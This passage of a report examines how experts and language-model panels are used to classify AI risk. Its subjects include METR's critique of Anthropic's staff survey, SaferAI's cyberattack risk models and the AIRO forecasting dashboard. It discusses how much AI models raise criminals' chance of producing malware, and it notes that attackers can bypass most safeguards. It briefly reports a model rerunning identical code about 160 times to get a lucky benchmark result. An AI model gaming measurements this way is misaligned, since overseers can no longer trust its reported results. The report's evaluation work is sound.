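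One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", and counted them among those who did not think the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant problem with how Anthropic presented the evidence. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people ended up below 50% and one did not answer. METR removed the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

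The sample size was another minor objection. If none of 16 randomly chosen employees holds a view, up to about 17% of all staff could still hold it (at the usual 95% confidence level). A larger survey would measure staff opinion more precisely but add no evidence about the model. Sixteen people is a normal size for an expert panel, provided they know different things and give usable probabilities.

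METR's other two significant objections were to the argument Anthropic built on the survey. Anthropic reasoned that a model that could not replace an entry-level researcher posed little risk of speeding up research dangerously. METR pointed out that progress might still accelerate enormously if a model did all the engineering, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction. Anthropic also treated AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as weapons research, without arguing that AI would automate those fields later. METR thinks this assumption is probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it.

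METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if the original report had been its only evidence. It relied on its own tests of the model, on examples of the model's mistakes that Anthropic supplied privately, and on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a field of research. Most of those months came after Anthropic decided, so METR's agreement supports Anthropic's conclusion but is only weak evidence for the method behind it.

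Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but didn't use it or ask for any redactions. METR wants future agreements to cover redactions only.

### Perceived and measured productivity

METR's remaining significant objection was that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. It had evidence from its own trial, published in July 2025, in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks on software projects they already knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use AI.

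The programmers were using models from early 2025, so the 19% figure does not measure how Opus 4.6 affects a researcher at Anthropic. The important result is the gap between what the programmers believed and what was measured, because they got the direction of the effect wrong even though they had done the work themselves.

That error made AI look better than it was. If Anthropic's staff had the same bias, they would have overestimated Opus 4.6, and their answer of "unlikely" would be more reassuring. METR didn't argue that the staff's errors ran in any particular direction. It especially doubted that people who have spent little time with a model can judge the most it could do with better supporting software. Staff who have only seen the model in its standard set-up could easily underestimate its potential, as the jump from 190-fold to 427-fold on the code task suggests.

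METR started a second round of the trial in August 2025 with newer tools. In February 2026 it reported that AI now seemed to save time, about 18% for returning programmers and 4% for new recruits, although both estimates were compatible with no effect. It didn't trust these figures because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted AI, so the true saving was probably larger.

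An experiment had shown why surveys are unreliable, but its own results became unreliable because it needs participants who are willing to work without AI tools. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work.

Anthropic has also learned to discount its staff's estimates. In a later survey, 130 employees estimated that AI had made them four times as productive, but the company believes the real figure is somewhat lower, according to the news site TokenFeed. Even an accurate figure would not show how fast AI research as a whole is moving. Anthropic expects that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling everyone's productivity, because each extra hour of research effort brings smaller returns.

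### What Anthropic relied on after the survey

Anthropic changed the threshold before METR's review came out. Under the rewritten policy, a model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, was the first to apply this version.

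Anthropic surveyed its staff again, this time 18 of them, and still asked whether the model could be a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. One respondent thought it already was, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its supporting software. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it talked to those five people, as the numbers had in February, but it didn't hold the conversations. Publishing the first answers was an improvement, but the company still asked readers to assume what a follow-up would have found.

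Five out of 18 is nearly the same share as the five out of 16 who initially said something similar about Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases. The comparison is loose because there were so few respondents and the two groups may have differed. But if a much stronger model gets about the same score as its predecessor, the survey is not much use for telling whether a model has crossed a threshold. Respondents may be raising their idea of what an entry-level researcher does as the models improve.

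In April the survey was only supporting evidence. The main reason for the decision was that the model did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers, especially the senior ones. Anthropic calls this a "qualitative judgment" by its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy and had talked to employees and watched how research was going. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgment.

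Anthropic published examples of the model failing. In one, a user found four factual errors in a tutorial the model had written, even though the user had twice told it to check its facts. In another, the model had finished speeding up some code and then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly rerunning identical code to get a lucky measurement. These examples are more informative than a count of survey answers because readers can see what goes wrong, but they don't show how often, since Anthropic chose them from reports of problems.

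Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) no longer reports a staff survey about replacing researchers. Anthropic judged the model to be below the threshold mostly from its experience of using it every day. It also looked at an index that combines the results of many benchmarks, on which Opus 5 scored 162.1 and the slightly older Mythos 5 scored 161.3, a difference well within the margin of error. Its internal measures of research speed showed no lasting doubling that it could attribute to AI. Anthropic adds that its staff would have adopted Opus 5 faster if it were a big practical advance.

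That last measure is clever because it depends on what people do with a model rather than what they think of it. But the company publishes only some of its internal measures, "for competitive reasons", so outsiders can't check most of them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, follows the same pattern. Its section on automated research has headings for the model's shortcomings compared with human researchers, internal measures of acceleration, the benchmark index and outside testing, but none for a survey. Anthropic judged the model to be well below its human researchers and engineers, and says that METR's testing supported this judgment, as it had for Mythos 5.

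According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic estimated in its August risk report that the pace of progress had not yet doubled, but it was less sure of this than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company was seeing signs that its models were speeding up research and development.

The February survey had many faults, but METR could criticise it in detail because it had fixed questions, a list of answers and a count. One officer's judgement leaves much less to criticise. If the survey was dropped because it gave poor evidence, a better survey would be a more useful replacement than an undocumented impression, particularly as the decision gets closer.

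### The OECD's computer scientists

An earlier expert survey rating AI against human abilities shows what a better survey needs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a test of adults' reading and number skills. In 2016 it asked 11 computer scientists to judge which of the test's questions AI could answer. It repeated the exercise in 2021, with four extra specialists in mathematical reasoning for the number questions, and published the results in 2023.

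Like Anthropic's staff, the experts had to judge what AI could do with further development, because no system had been built to take the test. The OECD told them to imagine adapting existing techniques to it, with no more than a year and $1 million to spend. Anthropic's survey similarly allowed for three months of "modest" improvements, but a budget and a deadline leave less room for differing interpretations.

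By the majority's judgement, AI in 2021 could answer about 80% of the reading questions and two thirds of the number questions. The experts largely agreed on reading but were deeply divided on numbers, and much of the disagreement came from how they understood the exercise. Some imagined a separate system tuned to each kind of question, and others a single system that had to handle all of them. The first group thought AI could do much more, so an average of the two groups' ratings would not have represented either view.

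The five Anthropic employees who had "a different threshold" in mind seem to have had a similar problem. But the OECD's organisers could trace the disagreement among their experts to its cause, because each expert had rated the same concrete questions. Answers to "Could it replace an entry-level researcher?" are harder to compare because the question is less definite. The OECD's experts also worked outside the organisation that wanted the answer, and had no product to release if they said that AI could not do something.

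### A survey that could be checked

An organiser who wanted to repeat Anthropic's survey could start from the work that entry-level researchers actually do. The question might be:

> On 1 January 2027 five engineers start building supporting software for the new model. On 1 April the company randomly picks 40 assignments it gave to new entry-level researchers in 2026, each meant to take about a week. The model gets the instructions and data the new researcher had, but not the finished work, and can ask a manager questions once a day. Two senior researchers, who do not know who did the work, decide whether they would accept each result. How many of the model's 40 results will they accept, and how many of the new researchers' 40?

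Each panel member gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for both numbers. The question doesn't mention a threshold, and it replaces "modest" improvements with specific figures of five engineers and three months. A company could run this exercise in far less time than it would take to wait and see whether anyone is replaced.

Two of the gaps that staff named in February were that the model could not manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and did not understand the company's priorities well enough to make trade-offs. The 40 assignments test the first gap but hardly test the second, because someone else has already decided that the work is worth doing. A second survey question should therefore cover a longer period in which the model has to choose its own tasks.

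A panel could have about 15 people. Some should use the model heavily, and some should supervise new researchers and so know what the assignments demand. At least a third should come from outside the company and get enough access to form a view. An outside organiser would question the panellists, who would have codenames, using the IDEA protocol. Anyone who had assumed an easier threshold than the one intended would find out during the discussion, whether their first answer had been alarming or reassuring.

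Seed questions are easier to find here than for weapons, because the company produces new data about its own work every week. The organiser might ask how many of the model's 500 code changes from last month the company later reversed. The company could also run a small trial. Since people now refuse to work without AI, it could randomly give them either the new model or its predecessor, and have the panel predict how much faster the work goes with the new one. If the company runs the exercise, it can also learn the answer to the main question after three months. Repeating the exercise with every major model would build a record of who judges these things well.

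This would answer some of METR's objections better than others:

| METR's objection | Effect of the new design |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest answer was "below 50%" | Answered, because people give full ranges |
| Leading title and wording | Mostly answered, though staff will still guess what the result is for |
| Follow-up with only five people | Answered, because everyone discusses and revises |
| Missing answer counted as a "no" | Answered if the organiser publishes every answer by codename |
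| Only 16 respondents | Partly answered by recruiting people who know different things |
| Doubtful calibration | Partly answered, because seeds expose the worst judges |
| Research could speed up without full automation | Not answered without a separate question about pace |
| AI research as a proxy for other fields | Not answered |

The question about pace would be much harder to write. Anthropic wants to know how much AI speeds up progress, which means comparing actual progress with what the same people would have achieved without AI. Nobody can observe what they would have achieved, so the panel's answer could not be scored, and seed questions about single tasks would be only weak evidence of its accuracy. Addressing the proxy problem would require specialists in weapons and other fields, whom a panel on AI research would not include.

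The design also does little about the staff's interest in the result, which METR did not list as a separate objection. An employee who says that a model has crossed a threshold may delay a release that colleagues have worked on for months, and may own shares whose value depends on that release. Staff may also lean the other way, because they are proud of the model and overrate it, or because they joined the company out of worry about AI and want to sound the alarm. In February the company knew who had given which answer, since it wrote to five respondents. Codenames would protect people from their managers but would not remove their interest in the result.

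Seed questions cannot detect shaded estimates either. An employee has no reason to shade an estimate of how many code changes the company reversed, because nothing depends on it. The same person could earn an excellent calibration score and then shade the one estimate that decides the model's class. Performance weighting would then make that estimate count for more than anyone else's.

The best check on insiders' interest in the result is to publish their estimates separately from the outsiders'. Suppose the insiders' median is 6 accepted assignments out of 40 and the outsiders' is 18. The insiders may be lower because of their interest, or because they have watched the model fail in ways the outsiders have not seen. If the outsiders drop to 8 after the discussion shows them those failures, the insiders' lower estimate probably reflected real knowledge. If the outsiders stay at 18, whoever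 sets the class has to choose whom to believe. At Anthropic that choice would fall to the Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive, who made the decision on Opus 4.6 and have a larger stake in the result than anyone on the panel.

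## Estimating how an AI model changes the chance of harm

A regulator can't tell how much harm an AI model might cause just from how many research assignments it can finish, because the harm also depends on who would misuse the model, how often they would try, what else might stop them, and how much damage a success would do. The research group SaferAI and its co-authors have tried to estimate these factors for cyberattacks. They treat a model's test scores as evidence and ask experts what those scores imply outside the test.

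### From a test score to a yearly loss

The method starts with a scenario for how the harm happens. Murray and colleagues combine published lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gives 560 possible combinations for cyberattacks. They keep the few that seem plausible and important, and for each one they estimate

> expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

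The chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each step, given that the one before it worked.

The figures for a world without AI come from incident reports and similar data, and an outside specialist reviews them. To test this review, the researchers sent one specialist 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, but the test was very small, with only one reviewer and three false numbers.

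Next they match each number with a test that should be relevant to it. The test must be unsaturated, and its tasks must have a clear order of difficulty. For about five tasks, from easy to hard, experts estimate an attacker's chance of getting through the step with full use of a model that can reliably solve that task (more than nine times in ten) but nothing harder. These estimates form a table for converting test results into probabilities.

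"Full use" assumes that the attacker has bypassed the model's safeguards, so a company with strong safeguards could fairly argue that its real risk is lower than estimated. The researchers could multiply the estimates by the chance that an attacker gets access, but they left this out because determined attackers can currently bypass most safeguards.

Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value from each of that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly damage.

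### The malware pilot

SaferAI first tried the approach on a single step. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) imagined criminals who have tricked their way into a large company and need working malware. Professional forecasters had put the criminals' chance of getting it without AI at 25%. The experts estimated how that figure would change if the criminals had a model that could solve particular puzzles from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles. Cybench records how long the fastest human team took on each puzzle, which is a rough measure of difficulty.

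The researchers invited 20 specialists, and 11 accepted. Seven finished the two-hour online workshop, but two of them had misunderstood the question, so only five people's answers counted for the harder tasks. The experts worked in two groups and spent 15 minutes on each task, five of them in discussion. These are their final estimates of the criminals' chance of success:

| Fastest human time on the hardest task the model can solve | Group A | Group B |
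| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

According to the published summary, the models of early 2025 would raise the chance to 30–35%, and a model that saturated Cybench would raise it to 40–65%. All five final estimates for the hardest task lie outside the second range, which describes the uncertainty around an average that none of the experts believed. A decision-maker would learn more from seeing the two groups' figures separately.

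Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have little technical skill, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a great deal. Group B thought that real attacks are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. The groups agreed on what the model could do in the test but not on how much that would help a criminal. Murray and colleagues conclude that more hacking puzzles would not settle this disagreement.

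Some of the gap may come from the discussions. The organisers gave both groups the same material and put colleagues from the same organisation in different groups. Yet after one discussion, the private first estimates for the second task were 35–55% in one group and 25–30% in the other. With two or three people left in each group, one persuasive member could have had a large effect.

The order of the tasks may also have affected the estimates, since some participants said they felt inclined to raise theirs each time the task got harder. Others asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the task every time or only once, details the clairvoyant would also have needed to answer the question.

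### How the range widens when steps multiply

An attack has several uncertain steps, and multiplying the estimates for each step compounds the uncertainty. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an expert thinks the chance of getting through each one is equally likely to be 20%, 40% or 80%. The middle values give a 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4% chance that the attack succeeds, while the lowest values give 0.8% and the highest give 51.2%. Small changes also compound, so if AI raised each middle value from 40% to 50%, the chance of success would nearly double, to 12.5%.

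A simulation would draw one value for each step and multiply them. Here there are only 27 equally likely combinations, so it is possible to count them all:

| Chance that the attack succeeds | Combinations if the steps' uncertainties are independent | Combinations if they move together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8% | 1 | 9 |
| 1.6% | 3 | 0 |
| 3.2% | 6 | 0 |
| 6.4% | 7 | 9 |
| 12.8% | 6 | 0 |
| 25.6% | 3 | 0 |
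| 51.2% | 1 | 9 |
| Average | 10.2% | 19.5% |

The expert's estimate for each step ranges over a factor of four, but the result for the whole attack ranges over a factor of 64. If the uncertainties are independent, the two extremes are rare. The other 25 of the 27 combinations fall between 1.6% and 25.6%, which is still a factor of 16.

The last column applies if a single unknown, such as how well criminals can use AI, makes all three steps easy or all three hard. The mosquito spray had the same problem, because both sprayings shared one unknown survival rate. The middle value doesn't change, but the average nearly doubles. The probability that the attack works more than one time in five rises from 15% to 33%, which could be enough to change the risk class.

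SaferAI's method accounts for some of the dependence between steps by basing all the estimates on test results and by taking every number in a simulation run from the same expert, so a pessimist stays pessimistic throughout. But it draws each step's value separately from that expert's ranges, which treats her uncertainties as independent. If she is unsure about all the steps for the same reason, the simulation will give too narrow a range.

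The researchers reply that linking every number to every other would take too much computation. They also admit that they ignore a link between the success rate and the number of attackers, although more criminals would probably try an attack if it became easier.

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the conclusions of a workshop where 22 experts discussed risk models of this kind. They think the assumption of independence is rarely justified, because a model that gets better at one step of an attack usually gets better at others. But a risk model with ten numbers has 45 pairs that might be linked, and estimating all those links would add uncertainty. They see this as a reason to use fewer numbers.

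An organiser could instead ask about the shared unknown directly. In the example, the panel would estimate the three steps once for skilled criminals and once for unskilled ones. This doubles the number of questions but takes far less work than asking about every pair.

### Fifty estimates from each expert

SaferAI's full study of cyberattacks, published in December 2025, covered nine scenarios, from simple phishing to espionage by a major state. Murray and colleagues used human experts for only one of them, a ransomware attack on a small company. Of the 43 specialists they approached, nine agreed to take part. The scenario had ten numbers to estimate at five levels of AI capability, so each expert gave 50 estimates with ranges, then revised them under the IDEA protocol. For the other eight scenarios, the study used language models to simulate experts and produce the estimates.

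In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage above the level without AI. The expected damage was higher still for an AI that could solve every task in the tests. None of the four factors (attackers, attempts, success rate and damage) accounted for most of the increase across the scenarios. These results rely mainly on the simulated experts. In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts estimated, the humans expected much larger increases, in some cases more than ten times as large.

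The human panel's distribution also had a long upper tail, and these few very high possibilities pulled the average increase in damage above the range that held the middle half of the outcomes. The same thing happens in the last column of the three-step example if the high value is less likely than the others.

Some individual answers were odd. One expert gave an estimate a third as large as the figure for a world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability.

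The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they might if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 across experts and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8. This check is a poor substitute for seed questions, because an expert who knows something the others don't has good reason to be both far from the average and confident.

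Suitable tests were also hard to find. The researchers looked at 24 and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench is a set of real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither test measures whether a model can deceive people, which is how many attacks begin. For the steps that involve deception, the experts had to judge a model's skill from its skill at hacking, a less direct inference than the one that divided experts in the malware pilot.

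The nine of 43 who volunteered may also differ from the 34 who didn't, for instance by being more worried about AI. Murray and colleagues call the panel a convenience sample and reply that few people know both AI and cybersecurity well. They also defend using experts more generally, arguing that nobody can run a realistic trial of state spies attacking their targets and that a trial can only test existing AI systems, whereas a panel can consider future ones.

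That is a fair argument for asking experts, but it doesn't make their answers accurate. Jackson and colleagues think elicitation partly makes up for weak tests, but warn that relying on it too heavily moves the uncertainty into subjective judgement.

### What happens when the test saturates

When SaferAI ran its simulations in October 2025, the best result on Cybench was about 55%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview both scored 100% with a single attempt per try, and it now considers the test saturated. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a small cybersecurity model, reaches a similar conclusion from other companies' models. It reports that the best systems went from solving under 20% of the challenges to over 80% in two years, and that the full challenges no longer distinguish between the strongest systems.

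Taken literally, the malware pilot's table now puts these models in its last row, where a gang with full use of one would succeed between 38% and 75% of the time, depending on which expert is right. Every later model falls in the same row, however much better it is at attacks, so a regulator who relied on the table would see no change in risk between Opus 4.6 and any of its successors.

Cybench can be made harder. Its makers also split the 40 challenges into 171 smaller tasks. In *CT0*, models got one attempt at each smaller task on a small budget, and the strongest model compared solved 56.1%. But the experts gave their estimates for whole challenges that a model could solve reliably, so the table has no row for this kind of score.

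New tests may help for a while. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* points to ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which came out after the older tests had nearly saturated and show large gaps between models again. Anthropic found in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Claude Opus 5 on both. But SaferAI would need a panel to estimate every number again to use either test, and the new estimates could go out of date as quickly as the old ones.

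The estimates for a world without AI also go out of date. Jackson and colleagues expect attacks carried out without AI to become harder to find as criminals build AI into their work. Researchers may then have to run trials with recruited participants to measure the difference AI makes.

### Checking the estimates and using them

The workshop's experts saw test scores mainly as a sign that a capability exists, and as a poor guide to how likely or damaging its use would be. They had no complete way to check risk estimates, because the catastrophes that risk models are meant to prevent haven't happened. One partial check is to vary each input and see how much the result changes. Another is to compare the estimate for a single step with the results of a trial in which novices attempt that step with and without AI.

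Murray and colleagues want to register their predictions before the results of such trials come out. One of their risk models also predicts that if AI saturates BountyBench, each ransomware gang will launch substantially more attacks that both steal and lock a company's data. Security companies could observe such a rise, and checking for it would be a better test than agreement between panels, which could all be wrong. But AI and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, so a rise in attacks wouldn't prove that AI had caused it.

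The total is probably also too low, because a handful of scenarios leaves out many ways to cause harm. The SaferAI researchers add that their ranges describe uncertainty about the average and miss rare, extremely costly attacks, which they think need separate estimates. Jackson and colleagues suggest that many current risk models may give lower bounds. Lower bounds are good enough for deciding which step of an attack to defend first. They are less useful for classification, because an estimate above a threshold is a reason to move a model to a higher risk class, but an estimate below it doesn't show that the model is safe.

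The workshop report also recommends building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but still show that the same defence would reduce it most, and a decision-maker could act on that. Murray is an author of both the workshop report and the SaferAI studies, so the report isn't an independent assessment of his method, though it criticises several of the method's assumptions.

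The workshop's participants generally thought that estimates should be updated in response to new evidence, such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or a result that contradicts an assumption. By that rule, SaferAI's cyber estimates needed updating within months of publication. Its human panels can't work that fast, because a single scenario takes the experts up to a month of part-time work, so SaferAI used language models for the other eight scenarios.

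## Language models as substitute experts

SaferAI's single ransomware scenario took weeks or months of its human experts' time. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) estimate in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months and that specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. A company may release its next model before the panel has reported on the last one. Some researchers have therefore started asking language models the same questions, because the models answer in minutes and can answer again whenever the evidence changes.

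### A panel of personas

Lorenz and Fritz keep the Delphi procedure but replace everyone in it with language models, including the organiser who writes the summaries. The five panel members all run on the same model, and each gets a different persona, a short description of an invented person. The personas for cybersecurity are a defender with ten years' experience, a malware analyst, an AI security researcher, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer.

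Each persona receives the question and the evidence, and gives a private estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. Another copy of the model acting as mediator then summarises the spread and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without recommending a figure. Each persona revises or confirms its estimate, and a program pools the results. It uses the mean for single probabilities, the median for skewed quantities, and an equal-weighted average of the distributions when the personas give quantiles.

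Repeating SaferAI's ransomware study this way took about 11 minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1, or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The organiser can also remove a piece of evidence or reword a question and rerun the panel to see how much the estimates change, more times than most human experts would tolerate.

### Predicting test scores

Nobody can check the panel's estimates of criminals' success, so Lorenz and Fritz first had the five personas estimate published scores from three hacking tests. They hid one AI system's score at a time and gave the personas the other systems' scores and short descriptions of all the systems.

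| Test | Average error, GPT-5.1 / Opus 4.1 (points) | Error from guessing the average of the other scores | Correlation with all names hidden | Correlation with everything shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BountyBench | 5.7 / 6.1 | 12.3 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | 4.5 / 4.9 | 20.0 | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | 5.6 / 4.9 | 16.7 | −0.40 | 0.92 |

The BountyBench correlations in the table compare systems within one type of task. Across all BountyBench task types, the correlations are 0.95 to 0.97, but part of that comes from knowing that AI systems patch flaws much more often than they find them. With all task types included, the two models' correlations on the three tests ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

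Hiding the names of the test and the AI systems removed most of the accuracy. Guessing the average of the visible scores can produce the negative correlations. A panel that always did this would get exactly −1, because leaving out a high score lowers the average of the rest. Describing the test barely helped, while naming the systems restored most of the accuracy. One persona estimated GPT-4o's score at about 30% because it judged the model probably weaker than Claude Opus (38%) and clearly stronger than o3-mini (22.5%).

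That is sensible, but it is interpolation between the systems the panel could see. On CyberGym, the estimates were furthest off when the hidden system had outperformed all of them. Regulators are usually in that position, because the model that needs a risk class is often the strongest yet.

In Cooke's terms, the hidden scores are seed questions, but they are very different from the target questions. A panel can place a model correctly between its neighbours on Cybench without being able to predict what a criminal gang would do with it. The personas also answered these seed questions in a single round with no mediator, so the good results come from averaging five first guesses, not from the Delphi procedure.

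The personas' ranges did worse than their averages. They contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test, and Lorenz and Fritz warn readers not to treat them as calibrated intervals. SaferAI's simulation draws its values from the experts' ranges, so if those are too narrow, the range for the total damage will be too narrow as well.

### Against three human panels

Lorenz and Fritz then compared simulated panels with real ones, this time with two rounds. In the malware pilot, SaferAI's two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel came within 5 points of the more worried group. Opus 4.1's panel gave even higher figures, which differed from that group's by 12.8 points on average. All the panels raised their estimates as the puzzles got harder. The human groups never agreed on whether puzzle-solving helps real criminals, so a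 simulated panel's agreement with one group is not evidence that the group is right.

The second comparison was with SaferAI's ransomware panel of nine. On probabilities the simulated panels stayed close to the human medians. On open-ended quantities they could be far apart, as these medians for the most capable AI show:

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
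| Number of gangs | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per gang per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Attempts per year (the two multiplied) | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

The two simulated panels' estimates of the number of attacks differ almost twentyfold. Their written reasons don't explain the difference, because both panels cite the same limits, such as law enforcement and a saturated market.

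SaferAI's simulated panel, which supplied the estimates for its other eight scenarios, erred in the opposite direction. Murray and colleagues ran five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 for one round, because a second hadn't changed the quality much. Compared with the human ransomware panel's estimates, its probabilities were within 6% on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. In places it also gave a smaller increase for an AI that could solve a harder task, although the instructions stated that such an AI could solve all the easier ones too. Murray and colleagues accept that their totals may be systematically too low. So for a single scenario, a simulated panel's estimates can be well below, near, or far above those of human experts, depending on the language model and the instructions.

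One gap between the personas' estimates and the human experts' came from the wording of a question. According to the ransomware study's worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. Panelists had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks, which, taken literally, is 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Four of the five personas in each panel started from that figure, while the human experts all started from $550,000, as SaferAI intended.

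When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate for the weakest AI fell within 6% of $550,000. They present this as a strength of the method, and being able to rerun a question for a few dollars is an advantage. But the mismatch with the human answers revealed the problem. A careful reader could also have found it in the working of GPT-5.1's personas, which mentioned the inconsistency, but Opus 4.1's written reasons never did.

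The second round made the error worse. One Opus persona first estimated $575,000. After the mediator reported that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its figure to $275,000, explaining that it "was an outlier on the high side". Rowe and Wright found the same weakness of Delphi feedback in people, and here it nearly removed the only answer that matched the intended question.

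The third comparison was with the 2018 ice-sheet panel. For the higher warming path, the human experts' median for the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 was 120 mm, and both simulated panels gave about 65 mm. For 2300, the two simulated medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Lorenz and Fritz then added observations from after 2018, which showed the ice adding a few tenths of a millimetre more than the earlier trend. GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%, including those for 2300. Lorenz and Fritz don't claim that a shift of this size is correct. A human glaciologist might well ask why two to five years of data should move an estimate for 2300 by a fifth.

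### AIRO, a risk dashboard without people

The Forecasting Research Institute has automated forecasts of catastrophe with its Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), which went online in September 2026. According to the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), AIRO uses the four eligible models that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with only one model allowed from each family. Epoch AI builds this index by combining many benchmarks into one scale. At launch the four models were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. The headline figure is the unweighted median of their forecasts, and the models do not discuss the forecasts with each other.

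A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. These are the forecasts of 10 September, beside those that the institute's human expert panel, LEAP, gave to similar questions in May and June:

| | AIRO, caused by AI | Human experts, caused by AI | AIRO, any cause | Human experts, any cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
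| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four models' forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Because AIRO always uses the top-scoring models, its panel changes as companies release new ones. If a new model that also forecast 1.5% had replaced Astra, the median would have dropped from 6% to under 4% without any new information about the world. In October, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reported AIRO's figure for 2050 as less than 5%. The institute publishes each model's forecasts separately, so readers can look for the cause of such a change.

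AIRO also collects forecasts that depend on AI progress. Each model predicts the top score on the capabilities index six months ahead, then forecasts the risk again assuming the score is higher or lower than its median prediction. When each model assumed a score at the 75th percentile of its own predictions, the forecast chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42. If a number like this were reliable, a regulator could use it to decide how much to tighten precautions after a jump in capabilities.

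The dashboard also includes smaller disasters, such as a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people or does equivalent damage. Harford sees this as an advantage because people can observe smaller losses and may learn something from them about larger ones. Those forecasts could eventually serve as seed questions, though it would take decades to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones on the rarer events.

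### Parity with superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's case for trusting these forecasts rests partly on ForecastBench, its running test of AI forecasters. The questions concern events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have memorised the answers. In July, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one observed would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the others the figure was about 15%, which is compatible with parity but also with a modest human lead.

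The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them, which it admits gets less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects that the superforecasters surveyed in 2024 mostly worked alone and hardly updated their predictions, whereas superforecasters normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment also suspects the language models of copying market prices, because many of the questions come from prediction markets and an earlier model's forecasts had correlated 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The copier line* that none of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten the market price.

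More recent contests still suggest that AI and human forecasters are nearly equal. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting competition, for the first time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate contest in which ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to rule out luck. A year earlier, the professionals had led by 20 points.

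The parity claim looks roughly right for ordinary questions that resolve within months, but risk classification is a different task. AIRO's models at launch were also different from the systems that reached parity in July, and Astral Codex Ten estimates that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

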